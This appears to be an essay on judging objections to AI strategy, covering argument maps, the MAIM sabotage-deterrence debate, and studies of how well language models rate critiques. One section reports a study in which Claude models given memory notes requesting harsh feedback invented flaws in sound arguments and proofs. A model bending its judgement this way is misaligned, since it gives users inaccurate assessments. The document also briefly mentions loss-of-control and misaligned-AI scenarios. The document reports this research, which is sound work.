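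Scoring questions separately ignores how their answers are related. The institute's project on *conditional trees* uses experts' forecasts to arrange questions in branches, so the next question can depend on the last answer. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 10%, but would say 16% if evaluators found a dangerous capability and 6% if they didn't. If evaluators find one, the best next question might be whether governments respond, with a risk of 8% if they do and 24% if they don't. If evaluators don't find one, governments have less to respond to, so a different question may be more informative.

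You can also look for the source of a disagreement without asking the people involved. The 2025 working paper *Why They Disagree* divides arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, and traces the disagreement about existential risk to the causal ones. Those causal premises are a good place to look for cruxes, but a premise is a crux only if the speaker would change their mind without it, and you'd still have to ask them that.

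### A crux belongs to a person

Ruth and Karl both assumed that the danger begins when a company releases a model. But a company may use a new model internally for months before selling it. If the worst damage would happen during those months, a test before release comes too late, and both of them should prefer a rule about internal use. That objection is decisive, but they wouldn't find it by looking for a claim they disagree about.

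An objection can be decisive without being a crux for the person who raises it. If a lobbyist who opposes every AI bill finds a real gap in one, the drafters should close it, even though doing so won't change his mind.

People can have cruxes that aren't about the plan. For both camps in the institute's project, one very informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. That may be sensible to consider, since peers may have noticed something you missed, but if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, nobody examines the plan.

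Even a large disagreement may not affect the decision. The institute scored questions by how much they would change forecasts, while the value of information in the last section depends on whether the answer would change a choice. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. With the concerned group's 20% risk, the policy saves 160 million lives in expectation. With the sceptics' 0.12%, it saves 960,000. If the policy is a reporting duty that costs a few hundred million dollars, both groups should support it without first settling their disagreement. They may need to settle it before they can agree on a ten-year slowdown that delays new medicines for everyone.

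## What does an argument map show about the weight of an objection?

Ruth and Karl could keep their disagreement in their heads because it depended on what outside evaluators would find and whether companies would act on it. An argument about a large plan may involve dozens of claims, and people lose track of how they're connected. An argument map is a diagram of the claims and the reasons for and against them. You can follow the lines from an objection up to the conclusion and see how much of the case depends on the claim it challenges.

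### Drawing one

In an argument map, you write the conclusion at the top and the premises that support it underneath. Suppose the conclusion is that a country would be punished for hiding a data centre from a treaty's inspectors. The argument needs two premises, that the inspectors would find the data centre and that other governments would act on the discovery. If either is false, the argument fails, so you join them with a bracket and draw a single line from the bracket to the conclusion.

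Three reasons support the claim that inspectors would find the data centre. An employee might report it, its electricity use might reveal it, or someone might notice that a shipment of chips had vanished. Any one of these would be enough, so the map gives each its own line.

Suppose each of the three ways of finding the data centre works 60% of the time, independently of the others. At least one then works 1 − 0.4³ = 94% of the time. If governments act on 90% of discoveries, they punish the cheat about 84% of the time. One critic proves that employees would never talk, which rules out one of the three ways and lowers the figure from 84% to 76%. Another shows that governments would act only half as often as you thought, which lowers it from 84% to 42%. The second objection reduces the chance of punishment about five times as much as the first, even though it only weakens one step of the argument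 while the first refutes a step entirely.

Reasons that look independent may share an unstated premise. If the army ran the hidden site, it could silence the staff, supply its own electricity and keep the chips out of the records. All three ways of finding the site would then fail together, so the map should include their shared premise that civilians run the site.

An objection's weight also depends on how it attacks. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished *rebutting* objections, which give a reason to think a claim is false, from *undercutting* ones, which give a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose someone argues that there's no hidden data centre because no employee has reported one. A satellite photograph of the building would rebut this. Learning that the staff of such a place could never contact anyone outside would undercut it, because you would have heard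 nothing either way. There may still be no hidden data centre, but you have one less reason to think so. If you have several other reasons, the objection may not carry much weight.

### Which arguments survive?

When people answer objections and then answer the answers, you need a rule for deciding which arguments to accept. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the best-known one in 1995. It uses only which arguments attack which and ignores their content. You can accept a set of arguments together if its members don't attack one another and, between them, they attack every argument that attacks any of them.

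Here is an example with three arguments.

- A: Satellites would reveal a hidden data centre.
- B: Its builders could put it underground, where satellites can't see it.
- C: An underground data centre would give off so much heat that satellites would spot it anyway.

Argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so you accept it and reject B. B was the only objection to A, so you accept A as well. You couldn't accept A without C, because nothing else attacks B.

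Now someone adds D, that the builders could release the heat into a river. Nothing attacks D, so you accept it and reject C, which brings back B and defeats A. Each new reply reverses the result, so whoever replies last wins, which is a poor rule when people can post objections much faster than anyone can assess them.

Two arguments can also attack each other, as when two analysts give contradictory estimates. Under Dung's most cautious version, you accept neither, while his more permissive versions let you accept either but not both.

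Dung's rule doesn't account for the strength of an objection. Even if there were only a 5% chance that a river could carry away enough heat, D would still defeat C, and A would still be rejected. Later versions add weights or probabilities, but somebody has to supply them, and in AI strategy that's usually the hard part. Dung's rule is more useful for noticing unanswered objections than for weighing them.

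### Threatening to sabotage rival AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang, makes a proposal worth mapping because several critics attacked it in detail and two of its defenders replied. The three writers expect a great power to sabotage a rival's AI project before it would let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence. If every government knows this, none should try to gain that control. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The sabotage would start covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. One trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research with no humans involved.

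The proposal needs at least five premises, all of them true together:

1. Governments fear what would happen if a rival built superintelligence first.
2. They can see how close the rival is.
3. They can sabotage its project.
4. The rival believes that they would.
5. Neither the sabotage nor the response to it leads to a major war.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* uses a simpler map with three premises. China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (which Delaney thinks is 70% likely), China attacks American AI projects (60% likely if it expects that), and the United States backs down (60% likely if China attacks). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the threat or the attacks slow AI development by at least six months. An objection that halved any one of these probabilities would lower the result to about 13%. Delaney also points out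 that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back, so his third premise affects his second, which a map can't show if all its lines run upwards.

He separates this prediction from the recommendation that governments try to make the arrangement work. You could accept his 25% estimate and still think they should try, or you could think it is much more likely and want them to prevent it.

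Critics attacked all five premises. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier critique by Wildeford and Delaney, compares the proposal with nuclear deterrence. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in a series whose authors give their own views. Three researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, wrote another critique. One of them, Mazarr, restates its main points and offers an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Hendrycks and Khoja defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

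| Premise | An attack on it | The defenders' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments fear the rival's success | The lead may stay small, and China could steal the models (Wildeford and Delaney) | Automated research could turn a lead of months into dominance |
| They can see how close it is | Counting chips and data centres won't reveal a better algorithm (AI Frontiers) | A recursion would take months or years, and the two sides could agree to inspections |
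| They can sabotage it | Developers would restart from a saved copy (MIRI) | Data centres and chip supply chains are hard to protect |
| The rival believes the threat | Fear of retaliation would stop the saboteur (Wildeford and Delaney) | Small attacks would show a willingness to go further |
| No major war follows | Both sides would be ready to strike on ambiguous evidence (Mazarr) | Any race to superintelligence carries this risk |

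### What governments fear, and what they can see

A government has two separate reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. Mazarr's main objection is to the first. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and much sooner in some fields than in others, so there would be no single moment at which one country could disarm the rest. Even if he's right, governments could fear that a rival would lose control of its AI, which Hendrycks and Khoja say would worry the rival's allies too. The objection therefore weakens the case for deterrence less than it first seems to.

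Mazarr also reports that, according to most accounts, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. This matters more, because a government won't attack to prevent any danger it doesn't see coming. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. That assumption is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than reports of what Chinese experts think.

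More of the map depends on the premise about seeing the rival's progress than on any other. You can't sabotage the right project if you don't know which one it is, and you may start a war over the wrong one. In an example from the AI Frontiers article, American spies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American officials and AI developers with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Satellite pictures of data centres wouldn't have revealed that. MIRI adds that developers can't predict how good their own next model will be at tasks such as finding software flaws, so a foreign spy has little chance of doing so.

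Inspections would help, and according to the proposal, the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand them. MIRI objects that this is circular. A government can't credibly threaten to attack at a certain point if it can't tell when the rival has reached it, and it can't tell without the inspections it hopes to gain by threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by pointing out that security at most AI companies is so lax that spies can already see a good deal. That works until the companies improve their security, and a threat of sabotage gives them a strong reason to do so.

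Several critics also complain that there is no clear line a country must not cross. AI research becomes more automated a little at a time, so the rival can always take one more small step. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer, which is that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no country seems willing to test them. But deterrence still won't work if the country making the threat can't see what its rival is doing, so this answer removes the objection about a clear line but not the one about visibility.

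### A fact that belongs in two places

That American nuclear threat also appears in Wildeford and Delaney's critique, but on the other side of the argument. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China hacked an American AI project, it would risk nuclear war, so it might decide not to.

Both uses of this evidence seem right. If a vague threat of nuclear retaliation deters cyberattacks on America's critical infrastructure, that's evidence that vague threats work. It is also evidence that China would hesitate to carry out the cyberattacks that MAIM depends on, at least if the United States treated its largest data centres as critical infrastructure. An argument map makes this easier to see than an exchange of essays does, because the fact appears once, with one line to the defence it supports and another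 to the premise it undermines.

You can also use a map to find objections that attack something the argument doesn't rely on. Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made nuclear deterrence work, including knowing who attacked you and being able to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because a government would attack a dangerous project before it succeeded and so wouldn't need weapons that survive a first strike. They also say the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it.

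That seems correct about the surviving weapons but dismisses the issue of proof too quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja want small attacks to communicate "rising discomfort" and a willingness to escalate. If nobody knows who caused a data centre to fail, or whether it was an accident, the failure doesn't communicate much. The rival could probably guess who was responsible, so this point about proof is weak. Dung's rule can't record that weakness and would restore the objection at full strength.

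### How repairing one premise can damage another

The RAND critics raised a simpler problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or carries on and gets sabotaged, so it may as well carry on.

Suppose success is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 10, and stopping is worth 0. If sabotage works 80% of the time, racing is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the government should race. The threat deters it only if sabotage works more than 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

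MIRI doubts that sabotage would work nearly so well. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, Abecassis has often seen the United States and China sabotage each other's projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. He admits the sample is small. Mazarr doesn't think missiles would stop them either, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

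Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. They also argue that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection. In the numerical example, if protection cost another 15, racing would be worth −5 and the government should stop. But if that protection also cut sabotage's success rate from 80% to 70%, racing would be worth 5.

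Another way to strengthen the threat is to attack things that have nothing to do with AI. If racing also brought a 20% chance of a war worth −100, the value of racing would fall by 20, and hardly any government in this example would race. But then most of the deterrence would come from the risk of war, and the premise that no major war follows would be much harder to believe. MIRI describes this as a shift from denial, which makes an action fail, to punishment, which harms the actor even if the action succeeds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

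Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. It might slow a reckless government, make it spend money on protection, and reveal its intentions while others still have time to respond. That's plausible, but it changes the conclusion at the top of the map from "nobody will race" to "a race would go more slowly and give more warning". The objection that sabotage only causes delay is decisive against the stronger conclusion but nearly irrelevant to the weaker one. Anyone defending the weaker conclusion has to show that the delay is worth the added risk of war.

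### War with and without MAIM

Defenders of MAIM reply that the critics' objection about war applies to races to superintelligence in general. This reply has some merit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would itself make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. If the danger were the same with or without MAIM, it couldn't help you decide for or against MAIM.

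But Mazarr thinks that MAIM would make the danger worse. He argues that the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, and that MAIM would make striking first official policy. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own projects and infrastructure harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience as a way to deter conflict; Mueller was one of the earlier RAND critics. MIRI would keep the threat but apply it much earlier, to advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to monitor. A case for MAIM therefore has to show that it is better than these options as well as an unregulated race.

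The alternatives have their own problems. Mazarr wants to hide and disperse AI infrastructure so that nobody can disable it, but Hendrycks and Khoja think a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. Mazarr's strategy also relies on the best possible intelligence about Chinese AI, so the objection that rivals can't see each other's progress counts against it too, though less heavily, because it doesn't call for bombing anything based on that intelligence.

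Delaney shows that the dispute affects practical choices. People who favour MAIM over an American race should want data centres in remote places, with security that isn't good enough to keep out every foreign government. People who prefer the race should want the opposite. He thinks both groups should support research on verification and alignment, so a funder choosing only among such projects may not need to settle the argument.

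### Evidence that mapping helps

Most of the evidence that argument maps improve reasoning comes from teaching. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen et al., 2018) studied a 12-week seminar in which undergraduates mapped arguments from philosophy papers and received weekly feedback. Over the seminar, their scores on the logical reasoning part of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, rose by 0.71 standard deviations more than a control group's. If the gains followed a bell curve, the average seminar student improved more than about three quarters of the controls. Graders who didn't know which course an essay came from also rated the seminar students' essays 0.87 standard deviations higher.

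That's a large effect, but the researchers didn't assign students to the seminar at random. The seminar also gave students plenty of practice and individual attention, which might have helped even without the maps.

Tim van Gelder, a philosopher who has developed mapping software, reviews a larger body of evidence in *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills* (2015). An earlier meta-analysis by Claudia Alvarez found gains of around 0.7 standard deviations in courses built on mapping, about twice those in ordinary critical thinking courses. Much of this evidence compares the same students before and after a course, so it can't separate the effect of mapping from that of everything else they learnt that term.

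*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on something closer to group analysis. The BARD system guides a team of analysts in building a Bayesian network, which is like an argument map with probabilities attached. Team members first work separately, then see and discuss one another's work. The researchers randomly assigned 256 people to work either in teams with BARD or alone with ordinary office software. They analysed 25 teams and 58 individuals on three reasoning problems over five weeks. The teams did better on each problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations.

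These effects are huge, but only one group had teammates and special software, so we can't tell how much the diagrams contributed. The researchers also wrote the problems themselves, to include the kind of probabilistic trap that BARD is meant to catch. Each problem had a correct answer to score against, which judgements about MAIM lack. None of these studies tested whether mapping leads people to choose better strategies.

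### What goes into the boxes

Large maps take a lot of work. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2022), by Clarke, Cottier and colleagues, tried to map the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI. The researchers built on an earlier diagram of disagreements in AI alignment, reviewed the literature, consulted experts and built a software model that could hold probabilities. The project is now mostly of historical interest, and it focused more on how AI might cause a catastrophe than on what governments should do. If drawing a map takes longer than checking the two or three objections that might change your choice, it is probably better to just check the objections.

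How finely the person drawing the map divides an argument can change the estimated chance that a plan will work. Someone who divides a plan into three premises and gives each a 75% chance, assuming the others hold, will conclude that it has a 42% chance of working. If she divided the same plan into five premises and gave each 75%, she would get 24%. Each premise should usually get a higher probability when the plan is divided into more of them, but people who are used to writing "75%" may not adjust.

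Omissions from a map are even harder to notice. Delaney says he treats the United States and China as if each were a single person making coherent decisions, although private companies make many of the American decisions. He also sets Russia aside for simplicity, while noting that it may have more reason than China to attack, since it can't otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in that position might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. On a map with only two countries, an agreement between Washington and Beijing could look stable because Russia was left out.

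## Can language models separate strong objections from weak ones?

Language models have made it easy to write claims that somebody else has to check, as curl's maintainers have found. It would help if the models could do some of the checking. It's hard to test whether they can do this for objections to AI strategies, because we have no answer key showing which objections are strong.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, avoid this problem by having people rate objections instead of conclusions. They study what they call conceptual questions, which people can make progress on by arguing, even though nobody can look up the answer or agree on a method for finding it. Much of AI strategy is like this. Their main example is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Philosophers haven't settled whether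 it's true, but its defenders and critics largely agree on which objections are serious. For instance, if someone defends it only for a finite world, both sides can see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness hardly matters.

### Rating 951 critiques

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all 951 and five other people rated smaller shares, usually without seeing where a critique came from. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes. Four of the six raters also wrote the paper, so their ratings may not match those of experts in general.

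Each critique gets seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the case would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out exactly what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it has nothing to do with criticising the text |
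| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one problem |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from centrality times strength |

Multiplying a critique's centrality by its strength gives an estimate of how much of the case it refutes. In the last section's argument about a hidden data centre, one critic proved that employees would never talk. That critique would score 1 for strength but only about 0.1 for centrality, because it lowers the chance of punishment by about a tenth, so the product is about 0.1. Another critic showed that governments would act half as often. That critique would score 0.5 for strength and 1 for centrality, because it attacks a premise the argument requires, so the product is 0.5.

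Raters often can't agree on how much of an objection's force comes from the strength of the attack and how much from the importance of the point attacked. If a critic proves that a voting system fails an unimportant test and calls the test crucial, raters could call this a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one. Cooper and her co-authors therefore compare only the product of the two.

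Correctness is separate from strength. An entirely true nitpick can get 0 overall, and a critique can refute a text even if several of its statements are false.

A critique should usually score 0 for strength if its only complaint is that a position's claims are unjustified. You could say this about any text, because every argument rests on some claims that aren't justified. The author doesn't learn which claim to defend, and the reader gets no new reason to doubt any of them. The same goes for "this policy could have other downsides", since anyone who proposes a policy already knows that. The raters call such a point "priced in". A critic who names one unsupported claim does slightly better, but still scores low unless the claim was already suspicious. To score well, the critic normally has to give a reason to think the claim is false.

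Appeals to authority also score 0. That rule suits philosophy better than AI strategy. If most experienced weapons inspectors thought nobody could verify a treaty, their opinion would be evidence even before they explained it.

The scores also don't measure whether an objection is decisive. Raters read each text literally, so if a text's only claim is that a voting system discourages tactical voting, the objection that the system elects extremists gets 0 for centrality. Someone deciding whether to adopt the system might care most about that objection.

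### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Philosophers often say that you can't derive a conclusion about what someone ought to do from purely factual premises. One text in the dataset claims to do it. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, this argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave that critique 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength. The premise only reports Aunt Dahlia's belief that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and you could accept the report while thinking she's wrong. Another critique finds the hidden "ought" in the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. Since her beliefs include the one about Bertie, accepting this premise means accepting that he ought to marry Madeline.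 All three raters gave this critique 1 for strength.

Claude Opus 4 rated the first critique 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall, one of its largest mistakes on the dataset. Its response included the charge that the premise "smuggles in normative content," despite also including the observation that the premise describes a belief. The two critiques begin with nearly the same words and both sound like something a philosopher would say, so telling them apart requires checking the logic. Cooper and colleagues found that prompts encouraging more thorough reasoning, for example by including worked examples, could help models avoid some of these mistakes, but not all.

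### How closely do models match people?

To measure how well people agree with each other, the team chose 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some. They then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed.

The team measured disagreement with a weighted average of the gaps between scores. The human raters were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average before the discussion and 0.06 to 0.07 away afterwards. GPT-5, the best model tested, was 0.17 away. This comparison slightly favours the human raters, because the final average includes their own ratings. On a larger set of 209 critiques, the ratings of a second expert, Caspar Oesterheld, were 0.139 away from Cooper's first ratings, and GPT-5's were 0.208 away, about one and a half times as far.

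Most of the large disagreements between human raters came from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. In one case the raters largely agreed about a critique's strength even though they held opposite views of its conclusion. That's encouraging for AI strategy, where people may never agree about conclusions.

The team also tested whether models could tell which of two critiques of the same text was better. A model's loss was zero if it put them in the same order as Cooper, and the difference between her two scores if it reversed them. Reversing a good critique and a terrible one therefore added more to the loss than reversing two mediocre ones. GPT-5's average loss was 0.080, against 0.173 for random guessing. Guessing gets half the comparisons wrong, so GPT-5's result is roughly like getting 23% wrong, with bigger mistakes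 counting for more. The smallest version of GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing.

The models were worse at predicting the human overall scores than at ranking critiques. Measured by squared error, only a few leading models did better than a constant guess of the dataset's average, just over 0.3. It therefore makes sense to trust a model's ranking more than its scores.

Even the models' ranking of critiques may look better than it should, because the critiques written by models are mostly weak and the long ones the team wrote are nearly always strong, so a model could do well by recognising who wrote what. But the newest models in the test date from August 2025, and later ones may do better. Letting a model "think" for longer didn't reliably help. It slightly improved Claude Opus 4.1's ranking and made Claude Sonnet 4's worse.

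### Well argued but unimportant

*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared the objections that people and a model raised to the same papers. The study used 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 submissions to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model much smaller than the leading ones, wrote one more review of each paper.

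The researchers split the reviews into separate weaknesses. They called a weakness higher-order if it concerned the paper's ideas, significance or treatment of its limitations, rather than missing facts or faulty procedures. On average, 45.1% of the weaknesses in a paper's human reviews were higher-order, compared with 37.9% in Gemma's reviews.

They also scored how fully a review argued for each weakness. A bare claim got 1, a claim with evidence got 2, and a claim that also explained why the evidence supported it got 3. Wider backing raised the score to 4, and dealing with a counterargument raised it to 5. Both averages were low, but Gemma's objections were more explicitly argued on average, scoring 1.752 to people's 1.581.

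A well-argued objection isn't always an important one. Suppose a model reviews a treaty on AI chips. It quotes the clause that gives companies thirty days to report a training run, explains why small companies would miss the deadline, and rebuts the reply that they could hire help. That objection would score 5, while "China will never sign this" would score 1. But the second objection matters more, because if it is right there will be no treaty, whereas the drafters can fix the first problem by changing thirty days to sixty.

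Asking Gemma for expert judgement mostly produced more argument. On a sample of 600 papers, a prompt that emphasised the importance of the research problem, the contribution and the fit between claims and evidence raised Gemma's argument score from 1.766 to 2.961. Its share of higher-order weaknesses rose only from 0.377 to 0.406, still below the human share of 0.446.

A weakness can be important without being "higher-order", since a mistake in the data can ruin a paper. The labels are also imperfect. Gemma, which assigned them, agreed with a human checker only 65% of the time about whether a weakness came with explicit reasoning. Qwen3-32B agreed with the checker 89% of the time, and most of the main differences remained when it wrote the reviews or assigned the labels. The direction of these results seems more reliable than their exact size.

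### Are a model's objections generic?

You can check whether an objection is generic by seeing whether it also applies to another plan. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) used a similar idea to test GPT-4's comments on thousands of papers.

GPT-4 commented on 3,096 papers from *Nature* and related journals and 1,709 from ICLR, and a program then looked for the same points in the human reviews. On average, 30.85% of GPT-4's comments on a *Nature*-family paper and 39.23% on an ICLR paper matched a point made by a given human reviewer. The overlap between two human reviewers was similar, at 28.58% for the *Nature*-family papers and 35.25% for ICLR.

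Next, the researchers shuffled the comments, so that the program compared what GPT-4 had written about one paper with what people had written about another. For the *Nature* family, both papers came from the same journal and subject category. The overlap fell to 0.43% for the *Nature* family and 3.91% for ICLR. It would have stayed about the same if GPT-4 had made the same complaints about every paper.

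This is good evidence that the points GPT-4 shared with human reviewers were specific to the paper, but weaker evidence about its other points. A generic comment that people rarely make wouldn't match any human review, before or after the shuffle. GPT-4 may have made many such comments, since it commented on the implications of research about seven times as often as people did. A generic complaint can also pass the test if it mentions the paper's subject. "Try more protein datasets" and "try more galaxy surveys" are much the same complaint, but the program may not have matched them.

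Nobody seems to have repeated the shuffling experiment with newer models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) comes closest. It counts stock phrases that could apply to almost any machine-learning paper, such as a request for more analysis of "hyperparameter sensitivity" (how much the results depend on the training settings). Each phrase appeared in a Llama model's reviews of 9 to 37 of 50 papers, a Qwen model's reviews of 2 to 24 and a GPT model's reviews of 0 to 8. None appeared in more than 14 of 192 human reviews. Counting phrases is crude, but the results suggest that the choice of model matters a lot.

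### A note asking for strict feedback

A model's judgement can also depend on what it has stored about the user. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested models that save notes about a user for later conversations.

In the first conversation, the user described a setback caused by lenient feedback, such as a failed exam, and complained about hearing reassurance instead of corrections. The model saved a note. In a new conversation, it received the note, an argument the user claimed to have written, and a request to comment briefly. The researchers used 40 valid arguments and ten notes from each model, and compared the comments with those the same model wrote without a note.

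Without notes, the five Claude models reported a flaw in at most 4% of the sound arguments. With notes, four of the five reported one in at least 45%. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from about 1% to 60%. The rate for GPT-5.6, the only model from another company, changed only slightly.

One of the arguments was that a business could both serve its existing customers and attract new ones. Without a note, Opus 4.7 didn't assert a flaw in any of ten attempts, and praised the argument for rejecting a false choice. When it reviewed the argument once with each of its ten notes, it asserted a flaw every time. One note, from a student who had asked for strict feedback, said "Rigor over reassurance". With that note, Opus 4.7 called the same move a straw man.

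Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked down a mathematical proof that human graders had given full marks. It did this in six of ten attempts with notes and in none of ten without them. One of the notes recorded that the user wanted blunt criticism of their arguments. The model objected that the proof hadn't established a lower bound, but the proof relied on the upper bound, which it had given.

This makes the model's objections much less informative. Suppose there's a 30% chance that an argument is flawed, and that the model objects to 90% of flawed arguments, with or without a note. An objection then raises the chance of a flaw to 97% if the model also objects to 1% of sound arguments, but only to 39% if it objects to 60% of them.

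Someone who wants to find the problems in their own plan is quite likely to tell their assistant to be harsh. A model with that instruction may invent objections to the plan. If you ask it to assess existing objections instead, it may find fault with the sound ones, and you could end up dismissing them.

The researchers designed these tests to provoke the failure, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. They also relied on two models to confirm that the 40 arguments were sound. Still, it takes almost no effort to turn memory off and use the same neutral prompt for every objection.

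### What a model can sort

A model can group objections that make the same point. The program in the shuffling experiment scored 82.4% at this, on a measure that penalises both missed matches and false ones, and newer models can probably do better. False matches are the more dangerous mistake, because a model might file every version of "China would cheat" under one heading, although hiding chips and misusing declared ones need different answers. The original wording of each objection should stay under its heading so that someone can check the grouping.

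A language model can also flag generic objections and prompt the critic to specify which plan and step are affected, and by how much. This gives some of the work back to the critic. ICLR tried something similar in a randomised experiment on 20,000 reviews, in which reviewers received optional feedback from a model. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 27% of reviewers updated their reviews, which became 80 words longer. Yang and colleagues add that the revised reviews were more specific and easier to act on.

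Models can write objections too, and may think of one that the author missed. But if you ask for twenty objections, you'll get twenty, however good the plan is, so you have to judge each one on its content. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a research survey, describes a study that found model-written reviews generally less useful to authors than human ones. It also describes a system that accepts a reported error only if two different models confirm it. That should reduce false alarms, but it will also discard some real errors that only one model recognises. When two models disagree about an objection to a strategy, it's better to have a person read it.

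After this sorting, a model can suggest which objections to read first, but GPT-5 made too many ranking mistakes for readers to safely skip the bottom half of its list.

A model can't settle an objection that experts disagree about. One text in the dataset is a proposal that the state move households until every district matches the country's ethnic mix. One critique of it is that people have a right to choose where they live. Four raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, and they still disagreed widely after discussing it. They differed over how far anyone proposing such a policy would already have taken that right into account. A model that predicted their average perfectly would output 0.42, and you couldn't tell from that number who was right, or even that they had disagreed.

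## How do these tests sort the objections to AI 2040: Plan A?

AI Futures Project was looking for objections to Plan A before it had finished writing the plan. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* described the method in October 2025, nine months before the plan appeared. You write a story in which your proposal succeeds, and at each step you ask what happens next and whether the people involved are following their incentives. If a government passes up an obvious way to get ahead, the story has to include a reason.

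### What writing the story can find

Some proposals turn out to have almost no content. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of AGI may find, when they try to write the first scene, that they don't know who builds what. Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. Retraining workers is a familiar response to earlier kinds of automation, but in a scenario where AI does all knowledge work, people may be retraining for jobs that AI will soon do too. "Beat China" fails one step later, after America has built AGI, because nobody has said what America would do in the year before China has it too.

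A policy can also miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, a company has an AI that makes its research fifty times faster and may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law that makes the company liable for damage hardly affects what it does next. The law's supporters could reply that they meant it for other dangers. The AI Futures Project accepts that answer, but then asks how likely it is that the law will matter.

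Using this method, the authors found a decisive objection to their own draft of Plan A and changed the plan to address it. The draft called for the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. But a robust agreement would be much harder without equipment to verify it, and much of that equipment didn't exist. The authors added a crash programme to develop it, which is now one of the steps Plan A recommends that governments take immediately.

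They admit that the method has drawbacks. A story follows one path and can't easily include probabilities, so readers can't see which parts the authors are confident about. It also doesn't show which details the plan depends on, so people may spend weeks attacking one it could do without. It takes a long time to read (the PDF of *AI 2040* is 90 pages long, according to Hamamoto). Writers may become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped, and may come to think a future is likely because they've imagined it in such detail.

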